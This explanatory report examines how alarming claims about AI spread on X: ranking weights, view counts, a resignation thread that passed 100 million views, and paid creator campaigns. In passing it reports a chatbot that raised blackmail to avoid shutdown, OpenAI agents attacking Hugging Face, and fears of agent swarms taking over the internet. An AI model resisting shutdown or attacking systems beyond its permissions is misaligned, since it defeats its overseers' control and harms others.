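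Another change in that release could matter more. X's software labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and Mick quotes X as saying that a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. In the August example, the alarming post would lose 0.060 points and end up level with the calm one. Mick could not confirm that X has turned on the final switch for this change. The code also contains a penalty, currently off, that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they get more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this pattern "negativity", and a grim warning that people share but don't want to "like" could easily fit it.

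Bekavac and Mayer audited the older code that X released in 2025 and found 13 places where the system depends on something missing from the release. For example, the public version listed the program's 30 ranking weights but set them all to zero. X published values for them in August 2026. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs, and some settings differ between groups of users in X's experiments. People outside X can use the code to learn how a warning can spread, but not to work out why a particular warning did.

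### What a view counts

A post's view count is the public measure of how far it has spread. According to X's *About view counts*, a post gains a view when a logged-in user views it anywhere on X, including in the feed, search and profiles. The definition includes no minimum viewing time and does not require the user to read the post.

Someone who looks at a post on a laptop and later on a phone adds two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. A million views could come from a million people, or from 250,000 who each saw the post four times. Promoted posts have view counts too, so a high count may partly reflect paid advertising. Some campaigns about AI also pay creators to post.

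The view count also leaves out people who see the post embedded in a news article or while logged out, and it cannot include those who see a screenshot on another platform or hear about the post on television. When newspapers report a resignation, the claim may reach many people who aren't counted. The number of views can therefore be well above or well below the number of people who came across the claim.

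### Broadcasts and chains of sharing

A post can spread online from person to person, as the phrase "went viral" suggests. It can also reach a huge audience by broadcast, when one source shows it to many people at once. The source may be a celebrity's account, a newspaper or the feed itself.

Suppose 1,000 people see a post and each passes it on to 0.5 others on average. They bring in 500 more people, who bring in 250, then 125, and so on, so the total approaches 2,000. In general, if each person passes a post to an average of R others and R is below 1, the final audience is the first audience divided by (1 − R). With R at 0.5, a post would need 50 million initial viewers to reach 100 million. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the audience keeps growing until the post runs out of new people to reach.

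Measured values of R tend to be below 1. *Going viral*, by the epidemiologist Kucharski, describes a 2007 analysis of marketing campaigns, co-written by Duncan Watts. A request for donations after Hurricane Katrina had an R of 0.77, which would turn 1,000 first recipients into about 4,350 in total. A detergent campaign had an R of 0.04, which would turn them into about 1,042. Seven advertisements on the Huffington Post had values between 0.5 and 0.9. Those campaigns are old and relied partly on email, where passing something on takes more effort than pressing "repost", so the values for posts on X could be quite different.

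Kucharski summarises a later study of Twitter itself by Watts and other researchers. Only 0.03% of the posts they examined got more than 100 shares, and very few of those popular posts spread through a long sequence of users. Most became popular through a single broadcast, in which many people picked up the post from one source. Long chains do occur, but a post with an enormous audience probably didn't spread through one.

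Kucharski had a similar experience on YouTube. He gave two talks on related topics in the same week of 2016, and the hosts posted them on channels with about the same number of subscribers. In about a year, one got around 10,000 views and the other over a million. The popular one had drawn around a hundred views a day for months before YouTube put it on the homepage and then began suggesting it beside other popular videos. Almost 90% of its viewers came from those two places. Anyone who saw only the total might have credited the talk itself or word of mouth.

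On X the two kinds of spread are harder to separate. A repost adds a link to the chain by showing the warning to the reposter's followers, but it also makes Phoenix more likely to show the post to strangers. A single repost by Elon Musk reaches more people than most newspapers do. A researcher would need to know where every view came from to tell how much each route contributed, and X publishes only the total.

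TikTok relies even less on chains. Its main feed consists largely of videos from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and TikTok said in 2020 that an author's follower count is not a direct factor in its recommendations. Watching a long video to the end is a strong signal. YouTube also gives heavy weight to how long people watch, and many of its views come from suggestions beside or after another video. A short text saying "I resigned" suits X, but on the video platforms somebody usually has to turn the warning into a story that holds people's attention, and that person may not be the insider.

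### Does alarming language travel further?

The formula favours an alarming post over a calm one only if people react to it more. The best-known evidence that they do comes from research on moral-emotional words, such as "hate", which accuse somebody as well as expressing a feeling. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (William Brady and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets.

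A change in wording that raises R by 20% can make little difference to most posts but a large difference to the few that were already close to spreading by themselves. If a post has 1,000 first viewers, raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its final audience from 2,000 to 2,500, while raising R from 0.8 to 0.96 increases it from 5,000 to 25,000.

But the finding is a correlation, and it has not held up well everywhere. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested it on new data in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). The number of moral-emotional words predicted sharing no better than the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared, a deliberately absurd measure. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a preregistered replication and a pooled analysis of many datasets, and again found a positive effect, though a smaller one. People who write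 angrily also differ from people who write calmly in their followers, topics and timing. These differences could affect sharing too, and analyzing more tweets does not rule that out.

Experiments can remove it by changing only the words. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of such experiments, showing randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Claire Robertson and colleagues analyzed Upworthy's records, covering about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). The study provides good evidence of a small effect, with each additional negative word in a headline of average length raising the click rate by 2.3%.

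When the same team looked at particular negative emotions, however, sad words raised clicks slightly and words expressing fear lowered them slightly. Most warnings about AI are frightening rather than sad, so the study is weaker evidence than its title suggests that fear draws attention to them. It also measured clicks by visitors to a news site, not reposts, and people may click on a story they would never repost under their own name or repost one they have not read.

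### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

A ranked feed does not necessarily contain more hostile or gloomy posts, even if people react more to them. Checking whether it does requires comparing it with a feed without the ranking, such as a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each of 806 users with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The users rated both sets. The ranked posts were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan, and more hostile to the other political side by the same amount. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be more hostile than about 59% of the chronological ones. That is a clear difference, but a user scrolling through the two feeds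 might not notice it.

The ranked posts also made users feel worse about the opposing side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users still rated these posts higher overall, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. The algorithm therefore gave people little that they preferred, though it was not forcing on them posts they disliked.

Results from Facebook and Instagram were more mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, those users saw less uncivil content, which fits the finding from Twitter. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking had been showing them less of both. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

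More recent studies on X have found that changing how the feed is ranked can affect users' attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US campaign. Over ten days, feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when these posts were moved down, and cooled by about two points when they were moved up. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological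 one did not move back, perhaps because they still saw posts from accounts they had followed through the ranked feed.

X has replaced its ranking system since most of these measurements. The Twitter comparison and the seven-week trial both date from 2023, when X used different weights and did not yet rank posts with the Grok-based transformer. A growing penalty for "Not interested" might well have reduced hostile content since then. The new system still ranks by predicted engagement, so the older results remain relevant, but the figure of 0.24 does not measure the feed in December 2026.

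### From politics to AI

None of these experiments measured warnings about AI. For those, people cite view counts, such as 6.1 million for Leike's thread or 100 million for Coxon's. These counts show that some alarming posts spread widely, but not that alarm was the reason. Nobody has counted the alarming posts that few people saw, and Leike would have attracted attention with almost anything he wrote that week.

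There are reasons to expect the findings about political posts to apply to warnings about AI. A warning that a company is gambling with everyone's life accuses somebody, as the tweets in Brady's study did, and it invites replies from people who agree and people who think it absurd. But much of what the feed experiments measured was hostility between political parties, and in the United States a person's party was a weaker guide to their view of extinction risk from AI than to their view of gun control. A warning about AI may therefore draw fewer angry replies, and more people may scroll past it.

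A platform could settle much of this in a week by showing random groups of users the same warning in either calm or alarming words and recording how many people in each group replied, shared it or pressed "Not interested". X can already run such experiments on its feed. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with a browser extension like Piccardi's, but they would learn only how volunteers behave, and people who volunteer to have their feeds altered may tolerate posts about algorithms more than other users do.

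## How one resignation post passed 100 million views in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The first post went up at 8:04 p.m. Eastern time and passed 100 million views within a day. Other people had left frontier labs with similar warnings, but their posts had drawn far fewer views.

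### What Coxon wrote

Coxon began by saying that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies were acting irresponsibly by "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third post, he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He had not mentioned extinction in the opening post. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

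Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes, but race to get there first because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) discusses the proposals near the end of his thread. Coxon objected to a private company launching the last stage of AI development from its own Slack, and thought a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

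Most of this is testimony about what colleagues think, and people immediately began arguing about whether Coxon was qualified to give it. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". But the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) pointed out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. Marcus considers the extinction forecast a fantasy, but he valued the thread for showing how people at the labs think. That distinction seems right, because three years inside two labs make Coxon a good witness to what colleagues there say to each other but give him no special knowledge of what will happen in 2030.

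Coxon also left two months before his stock options vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). This is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote.

### The first night

The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive on the resignation 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Critics such as Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, take the timing as a sign of an organised campaign. The story then spread quickly on X. Each post's ID number on X encodes when it was posted, so anyone can work out the order of the early reactions from the posts collected in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026).

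Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, shared the thread about 66 minutes after it was posted, writing "Concerning!" Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, posted his agreement 17 minutes later, at 9:27 p.m. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang followed at 10:19, and two minutes later the investor Bill Ackman, who is close to the Trump camp, also wrote "Concerning". Before 11 p.m. the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu was using the thread to promote his AI Kill Switch Bill. At about 11:30 Patrick Bet-David, a conservative podcaster, asked which country or company would be willing to stop first, though he thought none would.

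Within four hours the thread had reached a Democratic speechwriter, a hedge-fund billionaire, a congressman and a right-wing podcast host, none of whom works in AI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the story at 3:33 a.m. Eastern time, and Hubinger's agreement already made up half of the article. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said outright what Coxon had only hinted at, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

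### Congress, television and the White House

Many politicians responded on Wednesday. Chris Deluzio, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, shared Hubinger's post, not Coxon's, and wrote that "this is an emergency". Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for mandatory safeguards, a testing regime and talks with China. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Lichtenberg also reports that a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. More than twenty members of Congress called for action, according to Ian Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026).

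Some of the politicians who responded used the thread to repeat positions they already held. Lieu already had his bill, and Sanders had been working on a ban before Coxon resigned. The writer Claire Berlinski called the affair "a minor social media brouhaha" that would have no effect in Congress. Her remark is attached to *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026), an essay that argues the opposite. Cruz's response is harder to reconcile with her view, since a Republican had little to gain that week from sounding like Sanders.

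By Thursday 10 September, Coxon had told Anderson Cooper on CNN that humans might not be here in five years. He later appeared with Bret Baier on Fox News and with Ari Melber on MS NOW, where he said it could be "lights out" for humanity. On Friday the celebrity site TMZ ran *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). A column in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) marvelled that "one social media post by a guy no one's ever heard of" had started all the coverage.

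Anthropic first gave CBS a standard statement about the strength of its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further on Saturday 12 September in a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as writing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". On Sunday he told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). According to paddo, he also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

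Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but differed on the response. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon may not have prompted Amodei's essay. Amodei's stated reasons were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him the same weekend.

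President Trump responded to the warnings on Monday 14 September by posting that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and climate change, and that allies such as his AI adviser David Sacks had spent the previous week suggesting a "psyop". Elon Musk had also used the word "psyop" about Coxon's post, according to Duncan, but by Monday ABC News was listing him among the executives who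 wanted more government oversight.

Trump's posts gave the story another day of coverage. Less than two months before the midterm elections, they also gave his supporters a side to take in an argument that had drawn in both Cruz and Sanders.

### What the counters show

Several writers embedded copies of Coxon's opening post in their articles, and each copy shows the view count from when the writer saved it. In *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, the newsletter writer Hopkins (2026) gives 104 million views by Wednesday afternoon, less than 20 hours after the post went up. The copy in Josh of Arc's essay is older than the essay and shows 70 million. The copy in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) shows 167 million, and Osterhout's shows 169 million, which paddo also saw on the morning of 13 September.

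| When | Views | Likes | Reposts | Likes as share of views | Reposts as share of views | Views per repost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, undated | 70 million | 463,000 | 87,500 | 0.66% | 0.13% | 800 |
| 9 September | 104 million | not recorded | not recorded | | | |
| Between 9 and 12 September | 123 million | 656,400 | 131,400 | 0.53% | 0.11% | 936 |
| By 12 September | 167 million | 783,000 | 162,000 | 0.47% | 0.10% | 1,031 |
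| By 13 September | 169 million | 791,000 | 164,000 | 0.47% | 0.10% | 1,030 |

More than 60% of the views came in the first 20 hours. By the weekend the count had almost stopped rising, although Amodei and Trump were keeping the subject in the news. People who heard about Coxon in those later days mostly did so from sources other than the post.

When the post had 123 million views, about 0.5% of views had led to a like and 0.1% to a repost. The share of people who liked or reposted it was higher, because some people viewed it more than once. Huamani reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, and Lichtenberg wrote of 100 million accounts. X doesn't publish the number of people or accounts reached, and the true number must be smaller.

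These figures also don't show that 99.5% of viewers were unmoved. Most people scroll past most posts, including ones that trouble them, and some of those who reposted Coxon did so to mock him. The average repost brought in at most 940 views, which assumes that every view came from a repost. The real average was lower, because X's feed and Coxon's own followers supplied some of the views. Much of the audience therefore probably came through the feed and a few very large accounts.

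As the post spread, the share of views that led to a like fell from 0.66% for the first 70 million views to 0.33% for the next 99 million. X may have shown the post first to people who follow AI and then to people who don't, but repeat views by the same people would also lower the rate.

The thread's third post, which contains the sentence about killing us all, had 24.1 million views in the copy Zeteo saved on about 10 September, less than a quarter of the opening post's total. Most of the 100 million views were displays of the opening post, which accuses two companies of recklessness and does not mention human extinction. Nobody has counted how many viewers learned of the extinction claim from the headlines instead.

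Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's thread of May 2024 and roughly a million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026. Fortune states that its journalists used generative AI to research Lichtenberg's article. Paddo's post gives similar figures but cites Lichtenberg, so it is not an independent check. The uncertainty hardly matters because the gap is so wide. Coxon's opening post had about 28 times Leike's reported views, and would still have 14 times as many if Leike's true figure were double.

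Sharma's letter also had about 5,000 reposts, one for every 200 views. If that is right, people who saw it were around five times as likely to repost it as people who saw Coxon's post. Such rates are not a good measure of how persuasive a post is, because a small audience of interested followers will usually repost at a higher rate than a hundred million people who mostly saw a post by chance.

### Why this post and not the others

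Coxon's message was not new, so the post must have spread so widely because of luck or something that was different in September 2026. A useful explanation must also show why Leike, Sharma and the July open letter did not reach as many people.

Many people credit the post's wording for its spread, but the evidence is mixed. "Gambling with our lives" needs no context, whereas Sharma wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and the July letter avoided the word "extinction". Those two cases fit the explanation. Leike's fits less well, because his line about "shiny products" was plain enough to make headlines. The one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 was blunter than anything in Coxon's opening post, and Nate Soares has been saying for years that everyone will die. In Coxon's thread, the most frightening post drew one repost per 1,750 views, about half the rate of the opening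 post. This comparison is rough because posts lower in a thread usually do worse, but it gives little support to the idea that the word "kill" made the thread spread.

*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), an essay by an AI researcher who thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had dried out by September, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, warnings from before July should have had little effect and later ones should have spread. Leike's and Sharma's warnings fit, since both came before July. The July letter fits less well, because it appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure and Lichtenberg still counts it among the warnings that had far less effect. Perhaps a carefully worded letter is harder to share than one person's resignation. More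 incidents, at Anthropic and Meta, had also come to light by September. Still, the break-in allowed Coxon to do something Leike and Sharma could not, which was to tell Baier that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control them" and point to an event that viewers had heard of.

The mathematics news is a weaker explanation. Early that Tuesday, word spread on X that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution turned out to be partial and took 10,000 agents 88 hours, as Josh of Arc recounts. The same day, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. All this drew many people's attention to AI a few hours before Coxon posted. But if a busy week of AI news were enough, the earlier posts should have spread further. Leike's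 thread came four days after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, and Sharma's letter came in the same week as Zoë Hitzig's resignation and Matt Shumer's viral essay about jobs.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is hostility to data centres, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on. He says polls by several organisations show American opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer independently describes a backlash over electricity bills, local resources and jobs that had made AI a central issue in the midterms. If this hostility drove the views, Sharma, who posted as opinion was turning, should have got more views than Leike, who posted when hardly anyone objected to data centres. Sharma got about a sixth as many, though Leike was better known, which may explain some of the gap. None of the early reactions that Gilmour collected mentions electricity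 or data centres. The backlash is a more convincing explanation of what politicians did next. Candidates facing angry voters in November had a reason to speak up about AI that they did not have in 2024, and Trump linked the two issues when he complained of a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers".

According to paddo, the post spread so widely because people still employed at Anthropic confirmed it in the replies, which turned one person's claim into a disclosure. Sharma's case clearly differed in this respect, but Leike's differed less, since Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had more to do. The order of events on the first night also weakens the explanation, because Favreau shared the thread 17 minutes before Hubinger wrote anything, so it was already spreading beyond the AI world. Confirmation probably mattered more after that, and it explains the second day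 better than the first hour. Hubinger's post drew 21.8 million views, reporters could now write that a current head of alignment science agreed, and a congressman quoted him rather than Coxon.

### Cascades and luck

Another kind of explanation looks at how people respond to one another, and the simplest version is the information cascade. Suppose people must decide one after another whether a warning is sound. Each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and each can see what the others decided but not their hunches. If the first two people accept the warning, the third should accept it too, even with a hunch against it, because two apparent hunches in its favor outweigh one against. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements may contain only the information of the first two. If people with evenly balanced evidence flip a coin, there is a 2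 in 9 chance that the first two will both accept a mistaken warning.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein built on this idea in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), a law review article about American scares over pollution and food. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. When a claim is repeated, it comes to mind more easily and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein add that some people join in to protect their reputations, because silence would look callous or foolish. They also describe activists and others who start such cascades on purpose. The process works the same way whether the claim is true or false.

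Parts of September fit the description of an availability cascade. Favreau and Ackman offered one word each, and neither claimed to know anything about the matter. The Fox News column complains that journalists had "little idea how serious that threat is", while the volume of their coverage made the crisis feel closer. Hubinger, Marks and Benton don't fit the pattern, because they knew firsthand what people at Anthropic believed and had held these views before Coxon posted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they already hold once others have made it safer to do so. That describes the lab employees well, but the availability cascade better describes people with no inside knowledge, if their beliefs changed at all. View counts cannot show whether they did, so polls taken before and after would be needed.

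The cascade theory explains very little, though, about why Coxon's post took off and Leike's didn't. It predicts that some claims will spread widely and others won't, and that small early differences will decide which. It would have explained the result equally well if Sharma's letter had reached 100 million views.

On this explanation, the post spread mostly by luck. After YouTube promoted one of Kucharski's two talks, it ended up with about a hundred times as many views as the other, a larger gap than the one between Coxon's and Leike's posts. There is also a selection effect, because people have often left AI labs with a warning, and the most-viewed post was always going to be the one people tried to explain. A quirk of the feed might explain the view count, but it hardly explains why Cruz, Amodei and the president all felt obliged to respond within six days.

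The most likely explanation combines several of these factors. The break-in had given the public a reason to listen, a newspaper and some well-followed accounts spread the post quickly at first, Hubinger's agreement made it hard to dismiss, and the approaching election made it useful to politicians. Comparing the post with earlier cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, because there are more possible explanations than cases and most of what was new in September 2026 appeared at the same time.

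## Paid and organised promotion of claims about AI

Many claims about AI reach people because someone paid to promote them, though nobody has shown that anyone paid to spread Coxon's post. The arrangement is much the same whoever pays. A funder gives money to an advocacy group, which may hire a marketing agency. The group or agency recruits creators, who make videos or posts for their own audiences, and sends them a brief, which can be anything from a topic to a script. The creators publish the result, often labelled as an advertisement, though the label may not name the funder.

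A campaign group could post the same message itself for free, but hardly anyone would see it, because a new channel has few followers and the ranking algorithm has little record of people enjoying its videos. A popular creator already has a large following and a record of well-liked videos, along with viewers who may have trusted them for years.

### Creators who warn about AI

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, has drawn far more views by paying YouTube creators than by posting on its own channel. The videos on its channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

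SciShow's regular viewers would have watched an episode on another subject that week, so the 1.8 million views mostly reflect the size of the audience ControlAI paid to reach, not how many people wanted to hear about AI. The figure is also less than 2% of the view count on Coxon's opening post, although X counts views from people who scroll past a post, while people who start a video have usually chosen to watch it.

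Paying creators is a new strategy for the safety groups. For about a decade, their wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade universities, governments and other elite institutions. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, started a "digital media accelerator" that has funded 30 projects. The accelerator plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

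The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supports experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they publish during the fellowship is about AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work and videos about extinction both count equally towards the 60%. One group of about a dozen fellows included former climate activists and a recruit from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to novels. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women, mostly talks about jobs.

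The fellows also got advice on wording. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, told them to drop technical terms because "no one will understand you". He had learned to open conversations with strangers in bars and airports by saying "I think we might all die." Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He justified the new word by citing a detail deep in Anthropic's paper.

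That is one video with nothing to compare it to, and YouTube may have started recommending it for another reason. But it shows how a creator who needs an audience can drift towards the most frightening word that the source can support, with or without a sponsor. Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories about how AI might take over, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

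Creators who accept sponsorship don't necessarily fear that AI will cause human extinction. Green said in a statement that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposite view seriously. He has also interviewed people on several sides of the debate without sponsorship. Some sponsored videos don't mention extinction, but explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

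### Creators who promote American AI

Leading the Future runs the best-funded campaign on the industry side. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates. It started in 2025 and supports rapid AI development and light regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* describes the super PAC's offshoot, Build American AI, which runs issue advertisements and advocates federal rules in place of state ones. At its launch, the offshoot planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors.

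The campaign spread some of its messages through lifestyle influencers. Taylor Lorenz first reported this in WIRED in spring 2026, after SM4, the agency running the campaign, invited Lorenz to take part. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprints long extracts from the article. Creators were offered sums such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted them to mention China and America and "why beating China is so important".

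Build American AI also supplied sample wording. In one example, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, worries that it could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!" The script presents a talking point as something a parent happened to find out. Like the safety groups' messages, it appeals to fear, but the threat is China rather than AI.

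Two mothers with large followings posted videos in April that fit the campaign. Megan Linke said AI helped her stay organised and that it was important to keep building it in the US. Uche Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers that America should lead in AI innovation and job creation. Both labelled the posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, so viewers could not tell that it was tied to a super PAC with a stake in how Congress regulates AI. The Tech Oversight Project calls the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which goes too far because the labels showed that somebody had paid for them.

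A briefing document showed that Build American AI had started with "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and now also wanted left-leaning political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle influencers. Several other creators confirmed to Lorenz that they had received similar offers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relies on WIRED for its main points, so it adds no independent confirmation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article does not cover how the safety groups' creators label their videos, so it and WIRED's report don't show which side is more open with viewers.

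The Tech Oversight Project also describes the network as funded by OpenAI, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The public evidence for the first two is weaker. The Texas Tribune (2026) names as backers Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, rather than the companies themselves. A founder's donation is not a payment by the company, though people may reasonably wonder how separate their interests are. The evidence for Andreessen Horowitz is clearer. The super PAC raised $25 million in the first three months of 2026, all of it from the firm and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The donors to Build American AI, the group that ran the influencer campaign, are private, so its funding cannot be checked in the same way.

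By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Much of that money is not spent on claims about AI. American Mission, one of the affiliates, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune found no explicit mention of AI in it, only support for technology investment to "defeat China". Viewers could not have guessed that AI was the reason for the advertisement. Gober won the nomination.

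Election money also supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that backs such candidates.

### Is the fear manufactured?

David Sacks, a former White House AI and crypto czar who has since launched an AI super PAC, blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued since 2023 that donors linked to effective altruism built the field of AI existential risk with about half a billion dollars. In this account, the donors pay for institutes that produce alarming statements, journalists report the statements, and politicians respond to a worried public. Industry super PACs add that the resulting regulation would favour Anthropic. Two of the safety movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz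 and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company.

The donors exist and spent roughly that much, and the groups they support say openly that they want to change what people think. The dispute is over whether the spending caused the public's fear.

Tenbarge (2026), a critic of the industry, makes a different version of the charge. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Tenbarge wrote it after receiving many messages from anxious readers, some of whom could not see why a company would want people to think its product might kill them. The question is fair. If frightening people were good for the industry as a whole, its richest campaign, Build American AI, would probably not be paying mothers to say that AI keeps them organised. Tenbarge's theory is more plausible for a single company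 that markets itself as more careful than its rivals.

The usual reply to Sacks and Weiss-Blatt is that people were worried before most of the campaigning began. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. ControlAI's sponsored videos and the Future of Life Institute's accelerator came two years later, so neither could have caused the rise.

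The dates are less of a problem for Weiss-Blatt's argument, which is about the earlier grants. Two open letters from safety nonprofits made headlines between the two polls. But ChatGPT had come out just before the first poll, and millions of people tried it in the following months, so the timing fits either explanation. Pew also asked about AI in general, so people who said they were more concerned than excited may have been thinking of deepfakes or their jobs rather than catastrophe.

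The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic has some interest in showing that warnings about existential risk still need marketing. Even so, the finding fits badly with the claim that a decade of grants created today's hostility to AI, because most of that hostility seems to be about issues the grants were not for.

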